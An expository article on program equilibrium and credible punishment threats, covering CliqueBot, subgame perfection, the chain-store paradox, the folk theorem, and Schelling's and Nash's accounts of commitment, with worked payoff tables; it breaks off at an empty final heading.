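# Punishment threats written into source code: binding commitment versus later incentive

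## The prisoner's dilemma played by people and by programs

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual setting for comparing threats made by people with threats made by programs. In this two-player game, both players gain if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then picks the action. The program can contain a conditional threat to cooperate with programs of one kind and defect against all others. People believe another person's threat to punish only if they expect that person to want to carry it out when the time comes, whereas a program follows its instructions even if the player who wrote it has since changed their mind.

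### The single game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. In a simpler story from the same entry, Rose owns a red cap and Bill a blue one, and each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Each would most like to have both caps, but would rather keep the less attractive cap than end up with nothing. Each can give their cap to the other (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

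Suppose each player gets 2 if they exchange caps and 0 if both keep their own. A player who keeps one cap and receives the other gets 3, and a player who gives a cap away and receives nothing gets −1. Each cell below lists Rose's payoff first and Bill's second.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

An *action* is what a player does in the game, here cooperating or defecting. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action for every situation in which the player may have to act. In a prisoner's dilemma that people play once, neither player learns anything about the other's choice before moving, so a strategy is either a single action or the odds with which a random device will pick each action.

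An action is *dominant* if it gives a player a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other player does. Defecting is dominant here for both players. If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if Bill defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. She gets 1 more by defecting in either case, and so does Bill. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, ranks this dominance argument as the most powerful one for defecting and observes that it does not require the other player to be rational.

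A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player gains 1 by switching to defection. A pair with one cooperator and one defector is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator can move from −1 to 0 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1. Choosing at random does not produce another equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with probability *p* earns *p* less on average than one who always defects, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although each player would earn 2 more if both cooperated.

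The result depends on the order of the four payoffs, not their size. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses T > R > P > S for the required order, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. In the numbers above, T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1.

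The dominance argument compares Rose's two actions while holding Bill's action fixed. That is the right comparison when Rose's choice cannot influence Bill's, but in a program game it can.

### The program game

The program game puts a layer on top of the table of payoffs. It runs in four steps:

1. Each player writes a program in an agreed language and submits its text, without having seen the other player's text.
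2. A computer runs each program with the text of the other program as input.
3. Each run ends by returning an action, cooperate or defect.
4. The players receive the payoffs that the table assigns to this pair of actions.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, puts this in symbols. If the players submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first player's action is *p*₁(*p*₂), the output of *p*₁ when given the text of *p*₂, and the second player's action is *p*₂(*p*₁). Player *i* receives *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)), where *u*ᵢ is that player's payoff in the original game.

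The construction relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) traces this idea to John von Neumann. A program may ignore its input and always return the same action, or it may search the other program's text, compare it with something, and choose its action based on the result.

Each program has to produce an action, but some programs never halt. An obvious design is to run the other player's program and see what it does. If both players submit such a program, each run starts a run of the other, and this never ends. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld also allows a default that treats a program that fails to halt as having defected.

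Each program takes as input the other program's text, not the action the other is about to take. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, shows why this matters by comparing two rules. The rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" (C for cooperate) does not determine what happens when both players follow it, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. The rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids this problem, because the other player's text already exists when the program runs and the program can check it.

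The players choose programs, so programs are the strategies of this larger game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in these strategies, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one, given the other's. Unlike when players choose actions directly, a change in Rose's strategy can change Bill's action as well as her own, because his program reads hers.

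### CliqueBot

The simplest program that uses this is "cooperate if the other program's text equals mine, otherwise defect". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. Its *cooperation clause* applies when the texts match, and its *defection clause* applies when they differ.

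CliqueBot needs access to its own text. Oesterheld gives every program this access and adds that the results do not depend on it. A program cannot get this access by containing a full copy of itself, because the copy would be as long as the whole program and leave no room for instructions. Howard's solution is to write the program in two halves, with instructions in the first and the same instructions inside quotation marks in the second. To test another text, the program checks that the text's first half matches the quoted passage and that its second half is the same passage in quotation marks. Howard's BASIC version has eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and a closing END line.

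When CliqueBot plays another CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. Against an unconditional defector, a program that returns "defect" whatever it reads, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects and each player gets 0. The texts also differ against an unconditional cooperator, so CliqueBot defects even though this opponent is harmless. CliqueBot's player gets 3 and the other player gets −1. The next table gives all the pairings, with the row player's payoff first.

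| | CliqueBot | Unconditional defector | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium even when players can submit any program, not just the three in the table. Suppose Bill has submitted CliqueBot and Rose considers submitting some other text. Bill's program will defect because her text differs from CliqueBot. Rose's program can then cooperate, for −1, or defect, for 0. Submitting CliqueBot would give her 2, so any deviation lowers her payoff by at least 2. In the single game she could collect 3 by defecting against a cooperator, but here Bill's program defects against any program that would defect against it.

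Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium. If Bill submits one, it will defect whatever Rose submits, so Rose's program can do no better than defect for a payoff of 0, which an unconditional defector already achieves. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then the two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible but not inevitable, because two players who expect each other to defect, and submit unconditional defectors, have no reason to change their programs.

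CliqueBot is safe to submit. It cooperates only with its own text, which cooperates in return, so its author never gets −1. It does better than the unconditional defector in the first column of the table and equally well in the others. But it does not dominate the unconditional defector in the full program game, where the other player may submit any program. If that program cooperates with the exact text of the unconditional defector and defects against everything else, the unconditional defector earns 3 and CliqueBot earns 0. The best program therefore depends on what the other player has submitted, whereas in the single game defecting is always best.

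Howard illustrated the advantage with an imaginary tournament in which five CliqueBots and five unconditional defectors each play every other program once. With the payoffs used above, each defector scores 0 and each CliqueBot scores 8, because a CliqueBot earns 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and nothing from the defectors. Howard's payoffs give 1 instead of 0 for mutual defection and 0 instead of −1 to a lone cooperator, so each defector scores 9 and each CliqueBot 13.

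Howard answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, and so face no dilemma, by arguing that the programs need not be the same throughout. A program could look only for the part of the other program that handles the prisoner's dilemma and compare that part with its own. Two programs that differ in everything else would then still cooperate. The players' payoffs also stay separate, since Rose gains nothing from what Bill receives and would take the 3 if some program text could obtain it.

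### Where the idea came from

R. Preston McAfee described a self-recognising program of this kind in a 1984 unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard found the same result independently and published it in 1988; he learned of McAfee's paper just before the article went to print. Howard wanted a clear model of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision and should therefore both cooperate. The program game replaces this contested assumption about rational minds with something a computer can check. Rubinstein restated the result in 1998 for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 and extended the result from the prisoner's dilemma to games in general.

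Exact text matching is fragile. Howard noted that a few extra spaces in one line make a different program, so two players who both meant to cooperate defect against each other. Later, Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the text comparison with a simulation of the other program, and Barasz and colleagues replaced it with a search for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

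### Conditional defection with and without programs

People who play the game repeatedly can make their defection conditional without using programs. A player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round, which game theorists call a trigger strategy. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) begins its introduction to program games by comparing them with trigger strategies. A trigger strategy can punish because the players will meet again. A game played once has no later round, so a player who wants to cooperate only with a cooperator has to tie their action to the other's commitment in advance, as a program like CliqueBot does.

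Trigger strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and programs that read each other's code both sustain cooperation by threatening to defect against a defector. If both players foresee that defecting would leave them worse off, neither defects, and the punishment is never carried out. Game theorists commonly also require a trigger strategy to be subgame perfect, which means that a player must still find it worthwhile to punish after the other has actually defected. The definition of program equilibrium has no such requirement, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) lists credible commitment among the things that inspecting an opponent's code makes possible.

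## When a punishment threat is credible in a repeated game

To check whether a player would still want to punish after a defection, game theorists draw the game as a *game tree*. Each node is a position where someone has to move, each branch is an action available there, and each complete path ends in a payoff for every player. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts from one position and contains everything that can follow, provided the players know they have reached it. In a repeated game, a subgame starts at the beginning of every round, after every possible record of earlier play.

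*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including subgames that the players never reach if they follow their strategies. This matters for threats because nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

Reinhard Selten introduced the concept now called subgame perfection in 1965, in a German paper on competition among a few firms. Kamiński (2017) treats it as the formal version of what the economist Thomas Schelling had called an "incredible threat". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) renamed the concept "subgame perfect" so that he could use "perfect" for a stricter one.

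### An empty threat

A chain store, the incumbent, has a shop in a town. A possible competitor, the entrant, decides whether to open a shop there too. If it does, the incumbent can either accept the competition or fight it with a price war. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, uses these payoffs from Selten's version of the game:

| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 5 | 1 |
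| **Entrant enters, incumbent accepts** | 2 | 2 |
| **Entrant enters, incumbent fights** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant believes it. The entrant stays out, since entering would bring 0 instead of 1. The incumbent earns 5 and has no reason to change its plan, because planning to fight doesn't reduce its payoff while nobody enters. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

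The incumbent's threat to fight and the entrant's decision to stay out do not form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the subgame after entry, the incumbent earns 2 by accepting and 0 by fighting, so it would accept. The threat to fight is an *empty threat*, an announced punishment that the punisher would not want to carry out when the time came. An entrant who sees this will enter. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the entrant enters, the incumbent accepts, and each earns 2.

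The Nash test misses the problem because it compares complete plans, as if both players chose them once at the start. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this to John von Neumann's argument that any game tree can be reduced to a table of such plans. That reduction tends to hide when each player moves and what they know at the time. Selten's 1975 paper also notes that one cannot tell from the table alone whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect.

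### Defecting for ever

In a repeated game, the players' patience also matters. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. A payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1−δ) in total. The discount factor can be low because the players are impatient or because the game may well stop after any round.

An infinitely repeated game has infinitely many subgames, and a player can deviate from a strategy in infinitely many ways. The *one-shot deviation test* makes it manageable to check whether a pair of strategies is subgame perfect. With discounting, the pair is subgame perfect if and only if, after every possible history, neither player can gain by deviating for a single round and then returning to their strategy.

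*Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, proves by working backwards that it is enough to test a strategy against single departures. Suppose a player gains from a finite series of departures. If undoing the last one removes the gain, that departure was profitable on its own. If some gain remains, the same step can be repeated on the shorter series until only one profitable departure is left. An infinite series reduces to a finite one because discounting makes the payoffs from very distant rounds too small to account for the whole gain. Without discounting, the test can fail. In the notes' example, a lone player earns 1 by choosing *a* infinitely many times and 0 otherwise. Someone who always chooses *b* gains nothing by switching once, although switching permanently would earn 1.

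Consider the trigger strategy "cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for ever", with the payoffs from the cap story. While nobody has defected, Rose can expect 2/(1−δ) from following it. If she defects, she gets 3 in that round and 0 in every later one. She therefore prefers to cooperate if

2/(1−δ) ≥ 3, which gives 2 ≥ 3 − 3δ, and so δ ≥ 1/3.

After a defection, the strategy requires both players to defect in every later round. A player who cooperated for one round would get −1 instead of 0 and would not change later play, so neither player wants to stop punishing, however patient they are. The punishment is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of each round.

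The condition is stricter when the payoff from mutual defection is higher. For general payoffs it is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The LSE notes use T = 3, R = 2 and P = 1, which raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2.

The word "anyone" in the strategy also matters. Suppose each player reacted only to the *other* player's defections. If Rose defected once, Bill would defect in the next round, but her strategy would still require her to cooperate in that round because Bill had not yet defected. She would get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The strategy would therefore fail the one-shot test in the subgame after Rose's defection, even though it would still be a Nash equilibrium for δ ≥ 1/3.

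### Punishing with a dominated action

Some punishments are more severe than defection but leave the punisher with a lower payoff. Suppose each player has a third action, *Harm*. A player who uses it earns −3 whatever the other does. Against Harm, a player earns −4 by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects | Bill harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −4, −3 |
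| **Rose defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −3 |
| **Rose harms** | −3, −4 | −3, −2 | −3, −3 |

Defecting dominates Harm because it earns 3, 0 or −2, while Harm always earns −3. Defecting still dominates cooperating, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

A threat to play Harm for ever would not be credible. If Bill played Harm and Rose responded by defecting, he would earn −3 in every round when he could earn 0 by defecting too. If both played Harm for ever, either could move from −3 to −2 by defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) make the general point in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that when a punishment is endless, it may not be in the other players' interest to go on punishing after a deviation.

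A short punishment followed by forgiveness can succeed where the endless one fails. Let both players follow these rules:

1. Cooperate in the first round, and go on cooperating as long as both do so.
2. If either player does anything else, both play Harm in the next round.
3. If both play Harm when they should, return to cooperation. If either shirks, both play Harm again in the next round.

Under the one-shot test, we need to check only whether a player gains by defecting when the rules require cooperation or when they require Harm, because defecting is the most profitable departure from the rules in both cases.

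| | This round | Next round | Every later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate as required** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Defect instead of cooperating** | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| **Play Harm as required** | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Defect instead of playing Harm** | −2 | −3 | 2 |

The later rounds are the same in every row, so they cancel out. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3 − 3δ, which gives δ ≥ 1/5. Playing Harm is at least as good as shirking if −3 + 2δ ≥ −2 − 3δ, which also gives δ ≥ 1/5. The two thresholds are equal because either deviation gains 1 now and loses 5 in the next round.

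Bill would never choose Harm in a single game, but in the repeated game, playing it restores cooperation in the next round, while shirking brings another round of Harm. Rose, whose defection started the punishment, takes part for the same reason. The punishment is credible because, under these rules, both players do better by completing it.

With δ = 1/4, the threat to defect forever is too weak, since endless cooperation is worth about 2.67 and a single defection brings 3. Under the Harm rules, a defection brings only about 2.42 in total, so those rules can sustain cooperation. No punishment can sustain constant cooperation when δ is below 1/5. A defector can always secure at least −2 per round by continuing to defect, so defecting is worth at least 3 − 2δ/(1−δ), which is more than the value of endless cooperation, 2/(1−δ), whenever δ is less than 1/5.

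### The folk theorem

The Harm rules are a small case of a general construction by Fudenberg and Maskin. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. In the game with Harm it is −2, because Bill can play Harm and Rose's best reply is to defect. Without Harm it is 0. The *folk theorem* for repeated games concerns every achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that in a two-player game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can support any such combination if δ is close enough to 1.

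In their proof, the players follow an agreed path until someone departs from it. Both then use their minimax actions against each other for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the path. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but the players must still prefer finishing it and returning to the path over earning their minimax payoffs forever. In the Harm example, one round is enough.

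Older proofs used a sequence of punishments, in which anyone who failed to impose one punishment would suffer the next. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this approach can fail when players discount future payoffs. In their example, a punisher loses 2 in every round while holding the offender to 0. To make the punisher accept this loss, the other player has to threaten a longer punishment, which needs a still longer one to back it. Because players discount distant rounds, even an endless punishment does limited harm, and at some step no punishment is severe enough to enforce the previous one.

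*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu 1988) shows that the players do not need such a ladder. Any path that a subgame-perfect equilibrium in non-random strategies can produce is also the outcome of a "simple" set of strategies, which consists of the path and one punishment for each player. A player's punishment is the same whatever they did and whenever they did it. Restarting the punishment can be enough to deter a player who is tempted to escape it. The Harm rules have this form, and the punishment for either player is one round of mutual Harm followed by cooperation.

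With three or more players, the players may not all be able to hold one another to the minimax payoff at once, so Fudenberg and Maskin give each punisher a small permanent bonus after the punishment ends. This works only if the players' payoffs can vary independently enough to reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender.

Severe credible punishments can support cooperation, but they can also support outcomes worse than defecting forever. Adding Harm lowers the minimax payoff from 0 to −2, so patient players can now be stuck in a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both average −1. Subgame perfection rules out empty threats, but it doesn't determine which of the many remaining equilibria the players will expect.

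### A stricter notion of credibility

Some theorists doubt that a punishment is credible when it hurts the punisher. *Credible equilibrium* (Ismail, 2022) compares subgames that are identical except for what happened before them. If a player's strategy differs between two such subgames, it must earn the player the same payoff in both. A punishment fails this condition if it leaves the punisher worse off than if there had been no punishment. The revised version, *Subgame Credible Nash Equilibrium* (Seven), requires that the punisher's own later payoff not decrease.

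Both strategies discussed above fail, because a player who defects forever gives up 2 per round, and a player who starts a round of Harm gives up 5 in that round. Ismail proves that when each round has only one Nash equilibrium, playing it in every round is the only credible equilibrium, even if the game never ends. A player's future is then worth the same whatever they do today, so nothing deters them from taking an immediate gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only constant defection, for any δ.

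Ismail's condition goes beyond individual incentives. Once Rose has started defecting for ever, Bill would be better off in the subgame without punishment, but he has no action that takes him there. If he cooperates alone, he gets −1. The two players could leave the punishment only together, which is why Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study equilibria that survive when players can agree to cancel a punishment. Defecting for ever is vulnerable to such agreements, but Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, note that other strategies can still sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

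### When there is a last round

The Harm rules work because cooperation follows the punishment. Suppose instead that Rose and Bill play exactly two rounds and do not discount the second. Each would cooperate in round one. In round two, each would defect if the other had cooperated in round one, and play Harm otherwise.

If both players follow these strategies, each earns 2 in round one and 0 in round two. If Rose defects in round one, she earns 3, and Bill then plays Harm. Her best reply is to defect, which earns her −2, so her total is 1 instead of 2. She also gains nothing by changing her action in round two alone, because defecting is already her best reply to Bill's defection. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate in round one.

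But Bill would not want to carry out his threat. If Rose defects in round one, he gets −3 in round two by playing Harm and 0 by defecting alongside her. There is no later round in which renewed cooperation could make up the difference, so the threat is not credible. Both players will defect in round two whatever happened in round one. Since round one then has no effect on round two, they will defect in round one as well, and mutual defection in both rounds is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

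Without Harm, this gap between the two kinds of equilibrium would not exist. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, constant defection is the only outcome of any Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, there would be a last round in which a player cooperates with some probability. That player could defect in that round, gaining 1 whenever they would have cooperated, and then keep defecting for at least 0 per round, which is all they would have earned anyway. Harm changes this because it can push a defector's payoff below 0.

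A threat can be credible even when players know which round is last. In one of the LSE notes' examples, players repeat a game that has a good equilibrium worth 4 to each and a bad one worth 1 to each. They can also earn 5 each by cooperating, but either could then earn 6 by deviating. Over two rounds, they can cooperate first and then play the good equilibrium, or the bad one if anyone deviated. Complying is worth 5 + 4δ and deviating is worth 6 + δ, so the threat deters deviation when δ ≥ 1/3. The threat is credible because the punishment is an equilibrium of the last round. In the two-round game with Harm, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the last round, so players have no worse equilibrium to use as a punishment.

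### The chain-store paradox

In his best-known objection to this kind of reasoning, Selten extends the entry game to twenty towns. A chain store has a shop in each, and twenty potential competitors decide in turn whether to enter, knowing all the earlier moves. It seems natural for the chain store to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest.

Backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first, gives a different answer, as *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains. The incumbent will accept the last entrant because there is nobody left to deter. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the nineteenth town cannot influence the twentieth, and the incumbent accepts entry there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all twenty competitors enter and the incumbent never fights, earning 2 in each town, or 40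 in total.

Trockel describes what the incumbent might achieve by ignoring the backward induction argument. Suppose it fights the first seven entrants, earning 0 each time, and the next nine competitors stay out. It has then earned 45, with four towns still to come. The eighth competitor has to decide whether to rely on the argument that the incumbent will accept entry or on its record of seven price wars. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten found no error in the backward induction, but he concluded that well-informed people would not act on it and that explaining their behaviour required a theory of limited rationality.

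Later work kept the players rational but made the entrants slightly unsure about the incumbent. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) summarises two such models from 1982, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. The incumbent is probably an ordinary firm with the payoffs above, but there is a small chance that it is a "tough" firm that always fights. An ordinary incumbent then has a reason to fight early entrants, since accepting would reveal that it is not tough. With Selten's payoffs, the last competitor gains 1 by entering if the incumbent accepts and loses 1 if it fights, so it stays out only if it thinks the incumbent is more likely to be tough than not. Earlier competitors stay out at lower probabilities of toughness because they know that even an ordinary incumbent may fight. If enough towns remain, even a very small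 chance of toughness keeps them out.

Dilmé and Kolb add public news about the incumbent's type, which arrives after every round whether or not anyone enters. The news tends to expose an ordinary incumbent, so it gains less from fighting to build a reputation. They find that the incumbent still deters all early entry in a long game if its loss from fighting is no greater than a threshold that depends on how informative the news is. Above that threshold, it does not deter all early entry. The threshold stays finite even when the incumbent is almost perfectly patient. As the news becomes fully revealing, the outcome approaches Selten's, with entry in every town.

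Trockel leaves the entrants certain about the payoffs and changes the tree instead. Selten's incumbent can reconsider its response after seeing a competitor enter, but Trockel's incumbent chooses before the competitor decides, and the competitor does not see the choice. Trockel argues that this is the same decision problem, since the response takes effect only if the competitor enters. But because the competitor moves without knowing the incumbent's choice, the only subgame is the whole game. The pair "stay out" and "fight any entry" therefore passes the test that it failed in the original game.

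## Threats, warnings and promises: which clause of the program has to be binding

People who want others to believe a threat often try to put themselves in the position of Trockel's incumbent, which cannot reconsider its response once a competitor has entered. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described how they do this by *commitment*, an earlier act that removes or penalises later alternatives. He also distinguished threats from warnings and promises, which helps identify the parts of a program like CliqueBot that need commitment.

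### Schelling's definitions

A *threat* announces a response that the speaker would prefer not to carry out. A *warning* announces one that the speaker would want to carry out anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is usually a warning, because you would want to call, while saying that you will shoot is usually a threat. A warning requires no commitment, although the speaker may still have trouble proving that it is true.

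A *promise* binds someone to do a favour that they would later prefer to withhold. Schelling finds that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one of them with an incentive to cheat. Companies, for instance, benefit from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a borrower who could ignore the debt. A kidnapper may want to release a victim, but the victim may have no way to make a binding promise of silence. Schelling suggests that the victim could commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then reveal it if the victim talked.

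Schelling uses a small game to show what a threat can achieve. Bill chooses left or right, and Rose sees his choice before choosing up or down. The payoffs below fit his example, with Rose's listed first.

| | Bill chooses left | Bill chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose chooses up** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Rose chooses down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without commitment, Bill chooses left. Rose then gets 1 from up and 0 from down, so she chooses up, and Bill gets 2. If Rose instead commits in advance to choosing down after left, Bill would get 0 from left and 1 from right, so he chooses right and she gets 2. She does not need to promise to choose up after right, because she would want to do that anyway.

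Schelling treats commitment as lowering some of one's own payoffs. If Rose arranges to pay a penalty for choosing up after left, the penalty has to be greater than 1. If it is smaller, Bill knows she would rather pay it than carry out the threat.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the other player more than the person making it. Schelling disagrees. If choosing down after left gave Rose −8 instead of 0, Bill would still choose right, provided he knew she had committed herself. Her potential loss does matter if Bill might make a mistake, because she might then have to carry out the threat.

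### What makes a commitment work

The person making a threat must be unable to back out, and a contract may not be enough to ensure this. Schelling imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him at least $21,000, so the seller seems to have to accept $16,000. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and can threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet binds the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason never to renegotiate. A driver who approaches a crossing too fast to stop has made a firmer commitment, because only the other driver can still prevent a collision.

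A threat should also leave little to the threatener's judgment. Once it has failed to deter, both sides want to avoid the punishment and will use any ambiguity to escape it. Schelling therefore recommends attaching threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, so that the punishment is triggered by carrying weapons, for example, rather than by intending to use them.

Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that no finite description covers everything a country wants to prevent, so an adversary may find an equally harmful act that the description permits. Myerson prefers general principles to precise conditions and relies on sympathetic observers, such as neutral countries, to judge whether a response is appropriate. CliqueBot avoids this loophole by cooperating only with an exact copy of itself, but no observer can intervene when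 it defects against a harmless program.

The other side must also know about both the threat and the commitment behind it. Telling them may not be enough, since a caller can claim to have a loaded gun but cannot show it over the telephone. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. Nobody can choose to hold the machine back, but it does not deter an American general from ordering an attack, because the Soviet Union has not yet announced that the machine exists.

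CliqueBot can fail in the same way, because it influences Bill's choice only if he expects Rose to submit it. If he expects an unconditional defector, he may submit one himself, and both programs will defect. Rose then does no worse than if she had submitted an unconditional defector, but she would have got −3 if her program had responded with Harm, the more damaging action from the previous section.

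### Delegation to an agent

People can also make a threat credible by giving the decision to someone willing to carry out the threat. In another of Schelling's examples, Bill again moves first and Rose second, but Rose can irrevocably hand her move to an agent. Each cell lists the payoffs of Rose, Bill and the agent, in that order.

| | Bill chooses left | Bill chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 1 |
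| **Down** | 0, 4, 1 | 1, 5, 0 |

If Rose keeps the decision, she will choose up after left and down after right. Bill then gets 3 from left and 5 from right, so he chooses right and Rose gets 1. The agent prefers up in both cases, so if the agent decides, Bill gets 3 from left and 2 from right. He chooses left, and Rose gets 5. Even if she has to pay the agent's 2 out of her payoff, she keeps 3.

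The agent helps Rose because the agent would choose up after right, which she would not do herself. Schelling finds the same principle in car insurance, where an insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. He also mentions using sadists to guard prisoners, and proposals to give European governments nuclear weapons because they might be less hesitant than the United States to use them.

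Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) lists three kinds of agent that a defender could leave retaliation to: people with a strong desire to punish the offence, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self, changed into someone willing to retaliate. A submitted program works like the machines. It has no payoffs of its own, so Rose does not have to find an agent with suitable preferences or pay anyone to keep those preferences.

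### Nash's enforced threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which the players can make threats. Both players first announce what they will do if negotiations fail, and then make their demands. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, they have to carry out their threats. Nash assumes a mechanism that forces them to do so, because a player would generally not want to carry out a threat for its own sake.

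In Nash's model, threats matter because they determine what each player would get without an agreement. Suppose Rose and Bill can make side payments and share the gains from agreement equally. Mutual cooperation gives them 4 in total. If both threaten to defect, each would get 0 without an agreement, so each ends up with 2. If Rose threatens Harm while Bill threatens to defect, she would get −3 and he would get −2 without an agreement. Agreeing then gains them 9 in total, or 4.5 each, so Rose ends up with 1.5 and Bill with 2.5.

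Threatening Harm weakens Rose's position because carrying it out would hurt her more than it would hurt Bill. In Schelling's account, it does not matter who would be hurt more, because Rose demands a particular action and leaves Bill to take it or suffer the punishment. In Nash's account, the threat only sets the starting point from which the players divide their gains.

According to Myerson, Selten remarked in 1964 that the general theory of cooperative games assumed people could commit themselves to threats and promises, leaving out Schelling's question of how they could do so. In a program game, the computer that runs the programs provides the commitment mechanism.

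### Deterrence needs restraint as well as resolve

A player who punishes whatever the other player does will deter nobody. According to Myerson, the deterrent value of a punishment is proportional to the chance that it follows a provocation minus the chance that it comes without one. A country therefore has to convince its adversaries of both a threat to punish an attack and a promise to hold back if they comply. Myerson expects weak countries to have more trouble with the threat, because fighting is dangerous for them. Powerful countries may have more trouble with the promise, because others suspect that they will use their strength anyway.

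The same calculation applies to CliqueBot. Suppose Bill expects Rose's side to defect with probability *d* if his text differs from hers and with probability *p* if it matches. If he submits CliqueBot, his program cooperates and earns him 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*, on average. An unconditional defector earns him 3(1 − *d*). He does at least as well with CliqueBot if

2 − 3*p* ≥ 3 − 3*d*, which gives *d* − *p* ≥ 1/3.

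The threshold is 1/3 because cooperating lowers Bill's payoff by 1, while Rose's cooperation raises it by 3. If both of CliqueBot's clauses are binding, *d* is 1 and *p* is 0, so the difference is 1. If Rose can change her action after the programs have compared their texts, she will defect in both cases, so the difference is 0 and Bill has no reason to submit CliqueBot.

### Which of CliqueBot's clauses has to be binding

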